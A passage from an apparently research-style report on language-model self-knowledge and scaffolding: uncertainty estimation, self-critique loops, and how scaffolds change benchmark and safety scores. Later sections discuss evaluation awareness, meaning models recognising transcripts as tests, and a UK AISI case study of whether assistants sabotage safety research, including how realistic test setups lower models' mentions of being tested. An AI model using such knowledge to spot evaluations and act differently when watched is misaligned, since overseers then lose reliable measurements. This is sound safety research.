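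Only the last of these methods works without repeated sampling, so the table does not directly compare a scaffold with a bare model. The comparison with P(True) is more informative, because there the model had its own sampled answers in the prompt, plus examples to learn from, and still judged correctness less well than a program that grouped and counted those answers. The samples contained information about likely errors that the model did not use.

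Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are even better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath's results suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". That is a fair summary of the puzzle if "know" is taken loosely. The spread of a model's answers is a property of the network, given a prompt and a setting for randomness. One call draws a single answer from that spread, and nothing in the call has to report what the other answers would have been. Repeated sampling reveals the spread without showing that the model has any access to it. (Binder and colleagues, as described earlier, did find that a model could learn to estimate the spread of its answers, but only after special training.)

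A second experiment comes closer to comparing a wrapper with a bare model. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 lesser-known people, and software extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, the software generated questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three more times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This method detected false claims considerably better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

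The method can wrongly separate answers that agree. When a model gave 1998 as the launch date of a digital television service, and its other answers gave 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer. Semantic entropy can also be high because a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning a number with a factor other than itself and 1. A model that understood the request perfectly could give ten different right answers, and its semantic entropy would be as high as possible.

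### When every sample is wrong

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that the method cannot catch consistent mistakes, and that confident, systematic failures are the most dangerous.

The weakness is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy calculated from five samples had an AUC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations, reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

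The probes' success means that the activations differed between right and wrong answers even when the samples agreed. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also notes that a probe can find information about correctness that is missing from a model's reported confidence. But training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may not work on unfamiliar questions. Embedding regression, a simple probe, did worse when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

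Even where semantic entropy works, it ranks answers better than it estimates the probability that any one of them is right. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found this on trivia questions and real search queries with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-5.2. The scale is coarse when entropy is calculated only from the number of answers in each group, because ten answers can then produce at most 42 different scores.

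Another way to catch a consistent mistake is to show the answer to a different model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model generate an answer and a second model process the question and answer in a single pass, without generating anything. A program then measured how improbable each token of the answer was according to the second model. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen 2.5 7B assigned that year a low probability.

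On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. In the most striking pair, Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B. OLMo's entropy was near chance, with an AUC of 0.503, while Qwen's surprise reached 0.896. Qwen also answered 72% of the exam correctly, against OLMo's 56%, so the method may have worked well in this pair because the checker was more capable. Across all the pairs, however, it worked about as well when the two models were equally capable.

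Gorbett and Jana conclude that models cannot detect their own errors through introspection, because a model that is wrong has already committed to the wrong answer. Some of their own results are evidence against this. On trivia questions without a source text, Qwen 7B's entropy predicted its errors with an AUC of 0.823. The probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to Qwen's answers was a weaker predictor, with an AUC of 0.748, although Llama was more accurate on these questions.

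They also asked the second model whether an answer was correct, and its reply was far less informative than its token probabilities. This resembles the result for P(True) in Farquhar's experiments. In both cases, a program got more information by measuring a network than by asking it whether the answer was correct, and the network did not have to be the one that wrote the answer.

Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers better than their method does. Its drawback is that it generates extra text, and methods that do this use 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

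### Critics and second attempts

Sampling and outside checks can flag an answer without improving it. A critic is meant to do both, but early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback rarely improved their answers and sometimes made them worse. They traced some earlier successes to programs that used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

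The role of feedback is easy to overlook in a loop called "reflection". Reflexion, a well-known scaffold, has a model attempt a task, write down what went wrong and try again with those notes in its prompt. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared Reflexion with ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting. The test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent must find and move objects using text commands.

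| Model | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.0% | 17.2% |

Both columns are results for scaffolds. The Reflexion agents had up to five attempts at each task and stopped when one succeeded, so the simulator did the most important monitoring by detecting failure. The written reflections may still have helped. Qiao and colleagues had turned off randomness, so a retry with an identical prompt should have led to the same actions, and something in the added text must have changed what the agents did. This doesn't show that the reflections identified the right mistakes. Giving each agent the reflections from a different task would test that.

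**Critics with the same weights.** The review by Liu and colleagues reports that prompting a model to reflect improves its results on reasoning problems, but the benefit seems to depend on the model's size. In one study it covers, such prompts could harm reasoning models below about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These models fixed some errors but introduced new ones in the process. Larger reasoning models often criticise their own work without being told to, so the criticism happens in the reasoning trace instead of a second call.

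These results contradict the 2023 finding less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues tested models that had not learned to reason at length before answering, and developers have since trained models on problems with checkable answers. Such a model received outside feedback in training, even though it may have none when it reviews its work. More self-correction also doesn't necessarily make a model's confidence more accurate. The review describes research in which reflection barely changed a model's confidence, and a digit-manipulation experiment in which long reasoning traces improved the answers but made self-assessment worse.

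**Critics with different weights.** A second model can contribute knowledge the first lacks, as Qwen probably did for OLMo. Gorbett and Jana used the second model's surprise to decide which questions to hand over to it. On MMLU, this recovered more of the accuracy gap between the two models than a similar rule based on the first model's own entropy. The software replaced the first model's answer with the second's without giving the first any information about its error, so this was not correction in the usual sense.

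**Checks against tools.** A program can run generated code, try it on test cases or look up a date. This is the most dependable kind of feedback when the test is sound. A failed test is evidence about the code, and would be the same evidence if a person had written it. The model can read the result and fix the fault without any access to how it produced the code.

A high score after a round of criticism can come from the model's own judgement, another model's knowledge or an external check made with a tool. Final accuracy alone does not show which source was responsible. A first step towards separating them would be to give a same-model critic and a tool-based critic the same number of attempts and hide the correct answer from both.

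### Moving the monitor into the model

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get the same information from a single call, for example by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the network's activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced these probes in 2024 found that they reduced the compute needed while still detecting errors well. If so, the activations from a single pass contain information about how widely the answers would vary.

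The probe uses information from inside the network, but it is a separate program, and nothing in the model's reply depends on it. Liu and colleagues make the same point about a probe that improved an agent's decisions about when to use tools. The improvement came from an outside intervention, not the model's own judgement.

Another approach is to train the model to report the information itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes two methods, FUT and RLMF, that train a model to state a confidence matching the agreement among its sampled answers, or to hedge accordingly. After training, the model should be able to tell a user in one call what previously took many calls to estimate. The paper's own method, CSR, rewards answers for being both correct and consistent with the other samples. This changes which answers the model gives but doesn't train it to say anything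 about them.

Liu and colleagues report that adding metacognitive accuracy as an extra reward during training improved how faithfully models expressed their *intrinsic* uncertainty. A model can express this uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong. If it gives the same false answer every time, its samples agree perfectly, and a model trained only to match that agreement should state that answer with full confidence. Training on correctness could teach it to be less sure, but requires someone to supply the right answers.

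Researchers sometimes call semantic entropy an internal measure. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a proxy for "internal confidence" and compares it with the confidence that models state on a scale of 0 to 10. The label makes sense if it refers to a tendency of the network. But semantic entropy can be calculated only after a program has collected several replies and another model has sorted them, so a mismatch with the stated confidence does not show that the model was hiding what it knew.

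Qiao and colleagues trained a model to act on a judgement about itself as well as make one. For each step in a set of successful ALFWorld runs, they let the untrained model choose an action and sorted the result into one of three cases:

- If the action was right, the training text contained only the action.
- If it was wrong but the model corrected it on a second try, the text contained the wrong action, a marker for reflection, the reasoning and the right action.
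- If the second try failed too, the text contained a marker for knowledge, a relevant entry from a store of advice and the right action.

After training on these texts, the model generated the markers itself. A reflection marker led it to think again, and a knowledge marker made the software fetch an entry and add it to the prompt. This method, KnowSelf, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on ALFWorld to 84.3%, close to that of GPT-4o with Reflexion. The software fetched knowledge for only 15% of the model's actions. Two methods that fine-tuned Llama and also gave it knowledge at every step scored 75.4% and 77.6%.

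Knowing when to reflect or ask for help might account for only about 6 points of Llama's rise from its original 27.6%. Llama reached 78.4% with ETO, which trains on trial and error and uses no markers or stored advice. Some of the remaining 6 points could be due to the advice itself.

KnowSelf bears on the agency problem that Smart and colleagues raised about Digital Andy, where an application ran every search without any trigger from the model. In KnowSelf, the model's own output starts the search, and the software supplies the entry in response.

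### Removal, substitution and return

The table applies the three tests to these methods. Passing a test is a reason to credit the model with the monitoring. Where nobody has run the exact test, the entry gives the result that the method's design implies.

| Method | Removal | Substitution | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Fails: simpler estimates separate right from wrong less well | Mixed: another model can do the grouping, but the samples must come from the model in question | Fails unless the score enters a prompt |
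| A second model's surprise | Fails for errors that the first model makes confidently | Fails on MMLU, but the first model's own entropy wins on some trivia pairs | Fails if the software just replaces the answer |
| Reflexion | Fails: Llama drops from 51.5% to 27.6% | Unknown: another model might write equally good reflections | Probably passes: later actions change |
| Probe for semantic entropy | Fails: the model cannot report what the probe finds | Unknown: needs a comparison with predictions from the question alone | Fails |
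| Training to state confidence | Passes if the trained model is accurate in one call | Unknown: another model could learn from the same data | Possible: the stated figure can affect later text |
| KnowSelf | Passes for the request, fails for the advice | Unknown: another model might predict when help is needed | Passes: the marker changes the next step |

Semantic entropy gets a mixed result on substitution because it involves both sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. The model being monitored has no advantage in grouping, since GPT-3.5 grouped the answers from Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. But sampling ten answers from another model would measure that model's uncertainty instead. Those answers might still predict the monitored model's errors, since many questions are hard for any model. Gorbett and Jana cite research in which disagreement between models of similar size picked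 up uncertainty that repeated sampling of one model missed.

The return test also needs care. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could refuse to answer when semantic entropy is high, or search for better information. Such a program has both monitoring and control, so it meets the definition of metacognition used here. But the network may never receive the score, in which case its next answer to the same question would be no better. If the search results go into the prompt, they change the network's answer, but only the program acts on the uncertainty.

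Training can move an ability from the scaffold into the model without showing that the model has knowledge about itself. A model that learns to predict agreement among its own samples would pass the removal test, because it no longer needs the sampling program. But a second model trained on the same questions and scores might predict the scores equally well by learning which topics are hard. In Kadavath's comparison, models had a small advantage when predicting themselves, which suggests that there is more to learn than topic difficulty, though those models are now very old.

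### Who should run the loop

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that an agent should do its own monitoring. They focus on learning over time, so the monitoring covers the agent's improvement rather than a single answer. They call metacognition *intrinsic* if the agent assesses its abilities, decides what and how to learn, and reviews the results, and *extrinsic* if a fixed loop designed by people makes those decisions.

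They face the obvious objection that people also write the instructions that tell an agent to reflect. They answer in a footnote that it matters who exercises control during learning, regardless of who set the process up. By this standard, KnowSelf is a mixture. The trained model decides when to ask for help, but the researchers fixed the rule used to teach it when it needs help, and the model does not revise that rule.

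Three existing systems serve as their evidence:

- **STaR** has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the reasoning that led to right answers. The software chooses the problems and the training method, so almost everything is extrinsic.
- **Voyager** plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps a library of skills, tracks what it can do and proposes its own next task, but its method of learning stays the same.
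- **Generative Agents** simulates the inhabitants of a small town. The characters periodically draw general conclusions about themselves from their experiences, and these affect their later plans.

Liu and van der Schaar think these cases suggest that agents make more sustained progress when more of the metacognition is intrinsic, but they concede that confirming this will take systematic studies. Such studies are needed because the three systems do very different things, and the simulated townspeople are not trying to get better at solving problems. The best evidence is that Voyager did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by an expert. That compares two ways of running a similar process, though only in one game.

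They also give two general reasons to distrust fixed loops. One is that a loop designed for one kind of task may fail on another. STaR, for instance, needs problems with known answers. In the confidence experiments, however, semantic entropy worked on unfamiliar questions without any training, even though it is a fixed, external procedure. The monitors that had to be trained generalized poorly, including P(IK), the one closest to being part of the model. What a monitor needs may matter more than whether the model or an outside procedure runs it, and semantic entropy needs only a model that can answer the same question several times.

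Their other reason is that an agent may outgrow its loop. Farquhar's data offer some support for this, since P(True) seemed to improve with model size while semantic entropy's performance stayed about the same. A larger model's own judgement might eventually match the counting program. Liu and van der Schaar point instead to a study in which self-improvement loops became less effective as models' ability to solve problems outgrew their ability to check the solutions. Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite, that self-evaluation improved faster than the answers did.

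If checking does fall behind, handing the loop to the agent is a strange remedy, because the agent would direct its own learning with the same weak judgement. It could be better off with a test suite or a different model, both of which are extrinsic. Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work between agents and people over giving agents complete control. They recognise that a wholly self-directed agent could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

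They suggest testing an agent's decisions one at a time by asking whether a better choice was available. For a model like KnowSelf, that would mean running each step twice from the same point, once with help and once without. The experimenter could then count how often the model asked for help it didn't need, and how often it failed alone on a step it would have got right with help.

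## Experiments on situational awareness with and without a scaffold

A scaffold usually already has the model's name, the date and a list of tools, while checking an answer often takes some work. Situational awareness may therefore be the kind of self-knowledge a scaffold can improve most easily.

Researchers have seldom asked the same model the same questions about its situation with and without a scaffold, so the expectation that scaffolded models score far above single calls is largely untested. They have instead compared groups of models with single models, reasoning with no reasoning, and one test setup with another, and the results are mixed.

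Definitions of situational awareness also vary. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for knowledge of the surroundings, and counts knowledge of one's identity and limits as self-awareness. This report uses the term for both, because the same line of a prompt often supplies both kinds of knowledge.

### One question answered three ways

Most of a language model's training text was written before the model was named. If a user asks the model in a single call which model it is, it has to rely on what its developer taught it, and it may well give the name of a predecessor.

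The quickest way to help a model identify itself is to have the software add the model's name to the prompt, where the model can copy it. A tool can supply the name less directly, for instance by letting the model open a log of recent requests. If the log lists three models, the model still has to work out which one it is. An experimenter can check where a right answer came from by supplying a false name. If the model repeats the false name too, the score measures its ability to read the prompt rather than its self-knowledge.

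Extra computation can change a model's answers about itself without adding new facts. The model might reason that the latest events it knows about are from a certain spring, and infer which release that fits. Or the software might ask five times and take the majority answer, which makes the model's usual answer more common whether or not it is right. If the model gives its right name in 60% of replies and its predecessor's name in the other 40%, and each reply is independent, the majority of five will be right 68% of the time. If it gives its right name in only 40% of replies, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

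The software could also call a different model to identify which model wrote a sample of the original model's text, then add the answer to the original model's prompt. The answer would work like any other supplied fact, except that it may be wrong. To separate the second model's contribution from the effect of extra computation, an experimenter would give the original model the same number of additional calls for comparison.

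In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can identify each other in this way. They gave maths problems, political questions and other tasks to nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). Models then read the replies one at a time and chose the family each came from. They were best at recognising replies from their own family, and many identified over 90% of them.

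This may not be self-recognition, because a model that always named its own family would recognise 100% of that family's replies. The F1 score penalises such guessing by combining the share of a family's replies that the judge attributed to it with the share of the judge's attributions to that family that were right. On the maths problems, the GPT models' F1 score for their own family was 0.37. Two of the nine models were GPTs, so answering "GPT" every time would have scored 0.36 if each model supplied equally many replies.

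Judges correctly identified 14.9% of the models newer than their own training data, compared with 33.8% of older ones. Random guessing among five families would be right 20% of the time. A newly released model that relied on another model to identify it would therefore probably get a wrong answer.

Judges with stronger reasoning had F1 scores 2 to 6.5 percentage points higher on replies from other model families. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation, because the comparison was between different models. Choi and colleagues note that the reasoning models' training data may also have been more recent.

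Supplying a model's name can affect more than the answer to "Which model are you?" In another of their experiments, one model wrote guidance to help another solve 100 maths problems, with or without being told the solver's name. Including the name improved the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10% and made little difference to strong ones. The improvement was also more noticeable when a model wrote for itself or a close relative, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for another copy of itself.

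Choi and colleagues suggest that the models writing the explanations may have drawn on implicit knowledge of themselves. They also suggest that models may find explanations from related models easier to follow, but that would help whether or not the writer was told the solver's name. The name did change what the models wrote, so it passes the return test. The experiment doesn't show that a model could have worked out the name without being told.

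### More reasoning, same facts

Switching one model's reasoning on and off is a cleaner way to test the effect of extra computation. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark for self-awareness in agents, tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ways and scores knowing and acting separately. The table shows the results, in percent, for the "internal function" tasks.

| Task | Knowing, no reasoning | Knowing, with reasoning | Acting, no reasoning | Acting, with reasoning |
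|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 75.4 | 94.2 | 17.4 | 3.6 |
| Parallel | 8.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Multi-hop | 0.8 | 16.9 | 32.7 | 28.5 |

With reasoning, the model scored higher on knowing and lower on acting in all three rows. The benchmark's combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either score is low. With reasoning, the combined score fell from 28.3 to 7.0 on single-hop tasks but rose from 1.5 to 21.2 on multi-hop tasks. Whether reasoning made this model more self-aware therefore depends on the task and on whether acting counts as part of self-awareness.

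The distinction between knowing and acting resembles the one between monitoring and control. With reasoning, the model acted correctly even less often, so a developer who saw only the top row's scores for knowing might wrongly conclude that reasoning had nearly solved the problem. The result covers one model and self-awareness in general, so it is only indirect evidence about situational awareness. It is still a reason not to assume that a scaffold that adds reasoning will improve how an agent uses its self-knowledge.

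### Voting and debating about oneself

AwareXtend, from *Awareness in LLMs improves through collaboration* (Passaro, Marzeddu and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing whether a scaffold improves a system's answers to direct questions about itself. Several models answer multiple-choice questions about capability, mission, emotion, culture and perspective, and reach a final answer by voting or debate. Liu and colleagues, who describe the paper in their review, report that collaboration improved introspective awareness, meaning knowledge of one's identity, capabilities and objectives. They give no scores for single models or groups and don't specify the number of questions, which models took part, or whether they were copies of one model.

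The result therefore gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so it cannot support a claim that scaffolds raise scores far above those of single calls. It also matters which questions improved. AwareBench, the benchmark introduced in *I Think, Therefore I am*, covers the same five areas and defines awareness as understanding oneself as an AI model and showing social intelligence. A capability question might be whether the model can smell that milk has gone off. Questions about emotion and culture are mostly about people, so a group could raise its total score on such a benchmark without learning anything about itself.

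If the group consists of copies of one model, a vote is repeated sampling, like asking the model for its name five times. A debate can do more because the copies read each other's arguments, and a good argument from one may change the others' answers. Different models can combine their knowledge, but one strong member may account for the whole improvement. Comparing the group with its best member, as well as with the average, would help rule that out.

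A mixed group can sensibly vote only on questions about itself that have the same answer for every member. If a GPT, a Claude and a Llama vote on which model they are, no answer is right for all three. They can vote on whether they can smell milk, but anyone who has read a little about language models could answer that. Success on such questions would mainly show general knowledge about language models, and the substitution test would count against crediting any member with special knowledge of itself.

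### Recognising a test from a transcript

To study evaluation awareness, Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests and which came from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the highest AUC for separating the two was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. This suggests that chat transcripts were harder to classify, although the two scores may have come from different models.

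The 0.95 comes from a judge that read finished agentic transcripts and answered questions about them. The judge was not working as an agent itself, so the result does not show that scaffolds make models more aware of being tested. An agent's transcript can contain file names, tool results and error messages, all of which may reveal the test. Finding out whether working inside a scaffold makes a difference would require giving the same model the same test with and without a scaffold, and asking it each time whether it was in a test.

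EvalDetectBench uses a similar design with a new set of transcripts and a different way of choosing the questions. For each transcript τ, the software asks the judge K questions about whether it came from a test. It records each answer v as 1 for a test or 0 for real use, and takes the average:

$$P(\mathrm{eval})(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

The software calculates this average and the judge never receives it, so the setup is a version of the estimator. The score applies to the model and the questioning program together.

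Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions. To choose up to five for each model, they tried all 21,699 combinations on a fifth of the transcripts, then checked the best one on other transcripts. In a trial with 250 transcripts, the chosen questions gave AUCs of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. Using the five questions that Needham and colleagues had picked for GPT-4.1 instead lowered the AUC by up to 0.08, though GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either set.

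Adding questions improved the results up to about five to seven questions. This is fairly direct evidence that extra calls can help, since the model and the transcripts stayed the same. But choosing the questions required transcripts that people had already labeled as tests or real use. A deployed agent wouldn't have those labels, so the improvement came from both extra computation and outside information.

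In the main experiment, 12 models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Opus 4.6 the highest. Some of this performance could come from crude differences between the test and real-use transcripts. Chats made up 315 of the 413 test transcripts but only 188 of the 333 from real use. A judge that called every chat a test and every agentic transcript real use would have an AUC of about 0.60. The models did much better than that, but reporting chat and agentic transcripts separately would keep this shortcut from affecting the scores.

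Li and colleagues also had six models judge how test-like transcripts of real use from all six were. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Every judge, including those from other families, found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. On average, judges gave transcripts from their own family a score of 0.498 and those from other families 0.521. Lower scores were more accurate because none of the transcripts came from tests, but the difference was small, so familiarity seems to have helped very little.

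This is a rough substitution test. If models recognised tests through some special access to their own work, we would expect them to judge their own transcripts better than other models could. They were barely better, which suggests that the scores mainly measure how well a model reads the clues in a text. A model in the middle of a task might have other information, but having it read a finished transcript can't show whether it does.

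### Making the test more convincing

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models acting as research assistants would sabotage AI safety research. They compared versions of the test and also measured how often the models noticed they were being tested.

Such a test involves two kinds of software. One is the scaffold in the ordinary sense, which gives the tested model its instructions and tools and would also be present in real use. The other simulates the model's surroundings by writing the user's messages and generating fake tool results. Souly and colleagues call the two together a scaffold, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

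Souly and colleagues built their setup on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another. The testing model writes the tested model's instructions, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the tool results. Without enough guidance, it sometimes defined suspiciously convenient tools or returned results that looked fake. The researchers therefore studied the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and built a version that gave the tested model similar instructions and a fixed set of tools. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the testing model.

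To see whether this was more realistic, they showed models two transcripts at a time and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 picked the transcript from the original Petri over the one from the new version 74% of the time. They also took ordinary coding tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code and ran them in the new setup. Most models did worse than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

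The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. In their explanations, they often noted that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. Better simulation can't remove that clue, because it comes from the task itself.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Every model did so significantly less often in the new setup than in the original Petri, though the researchers don't give the size of the drop in the text. Changing the software around a model therefore lowered its expressed awareness of its situation.

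It is hard to say which part of the software was responsible, because the new version changed the model's instructions and tools and probably also helped the testing model produce more believable results. An experimenter could separate the two effects by running four versions of the test, pairing the old and new instructions and tools with the old and new ways of simulating the surroundings. Souly and colleagues didn't need to do this, since their aim was a realistic test.

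The scenarios falsely presented the tested model as "Claude Internal", an assistant working inside Anthropic. A model with good situational awareness would have had reason to doubt this. Opus 4.5 was sometimes unsure but rarely challenged the user outright. A line in the prompt can therefore give a model a false belief about its situation as easily as a true one.

Some of the fall may come from how the apparatus ends a conversation. When the tested model mentions a test, the testing model can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The comparison with Petri used only the last branch of each conversation, so a mention in an earlier branch might not count. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the testing model may be finding branches where evaluation awareness is present but it fails to detect it, though they expect this effect to be small for the models involved.

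The same experiments provide another comparison of reasoning with no reasoning. Averaged over all the scenarios, the two models mentioned a possible test at these rates:

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The increases are modest, at 4.4 and 9.8 percentage points, and a model that writes more has more chances to mention a test. The researchers also counted passing mentions by models that went on to treat the situation as real. Training may matter far more than reasoning or the scaffold. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 expressed evaluation awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

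GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning traces, and it generally wrote little when using tools. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues describe work by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to detect evaluation awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers have changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering activations related to this awareness. A more convincing setup might make a model less aware that it is in a test or only less likely to say so, and counting mentions can't distinguish the two.

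## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

Souly and colleagues changed several parts of their setup at once. A cleaner experiment keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only the scaffold. Few researchers have done this for self-knowledge, but two large studies from 2026 used this design for problem-solving and safety.

Each score from such an experiment measures one model in one scaffold on one set of questions. If an agent gets 70% of its answers right, that figure depends on what the network can do, what the scaffold looked up, how it split up the task, and how many answers it lost because it couldn't parse them. Someone choosing a product needs this combined figure, but it describes the model itself only if other sensible scaffolds would give roughly the same result, which researchers can find out only by testing some.

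### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 tasks for general-purpose assistants, sorted into three levels of difficulty. Solving them takes several steps and can involve browsing the web or reading files. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Each model had three attempts at every question in each of three scaffolds, with its reasoning mode off:

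- **ReAct** alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** divides the work between three roles. One plans, one carries out the steps, and one reviews progress and either asks for changes or ends the task.
- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a plan without using any tools, then gives it the plan in a fresh prompt to carry out.

The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 points at Level 2, where it got 56% of the answers right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

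| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty runs crashed because the software could not read an error code that Anthropic's service returned when fetching web pages. Counting them as wrong halves the gap for Opus. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the crash had nothing to do with the model's answer, but runs that hit a fetching error may have involved harder questions. If so, 28 points is somewhat too high.

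The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so Starace treats the comparison between them as the clean one. In a statistical model covering both levels, Opus gained about equally from each of those two, so the tools could account for much of its 28-point gain. The evidence that structure matters is stronger for Haiku, which scored only 22.6% at Level 1 with planner-then-executor, clearly below its result with Planner-Actor-Rater.

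Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. A test of whether the scaffolds' effects differed between models gave p < 0.0001 regardless of how the analysis treated the faulty runs.

At Level 2, agents using ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. But after a tool error, they reached the right answer only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that the rater may have caught some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this.

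### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

Every GAIA result came from a scaffold, so the experiment cannot show how much any scaffold improved on a single call. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) included direct calls as a baseline. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 answers after exclusions. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

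One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. Another added a critic, a call to the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model could then revise its original answer once. The last, *map-reduce*, had the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call and combine the results. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

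| Benchmark | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce also lowered scores on the bias questions, but it raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points. Its average effect on sycophancy was close to zero because models moved in opposite directions. Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

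The critic's small average effect similarly combines a gain on some questions with a loss on others. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "can't tell". The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but where the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic seems to have made models more hesitant whether or not the question could be answered. On a test made up mostly of unanswerable questions, that would look like a better grasp of their own limits.

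The ReAct result calls for caution for a different reason. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 records with the relevant data contained one. In most cases, the model therefore answered in one call, much as it did without the scaffold.

Gringras ran three further experiments to find out what made the difference:

- **Restoring lost information.** The calls that answered the sub-questions usually didn't receive the multiple-choice options. On 200 questions, giving the options back recovered 91% of the loss for Opus and between 40% and 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama.
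- **Adding reasoning without splitting the task.** Asking five models to reason step by step in a single call changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce cost the same models between 5.5 and 30 points on the same questions.
- **Keeping the number of calls fixed.** Three chains made the same four calls but gave the model different instructions. The chain with minimal instructions changed no model's score on the bias questions by more than 4 points. The one with the strongest warnings about bias lowered the score by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral.

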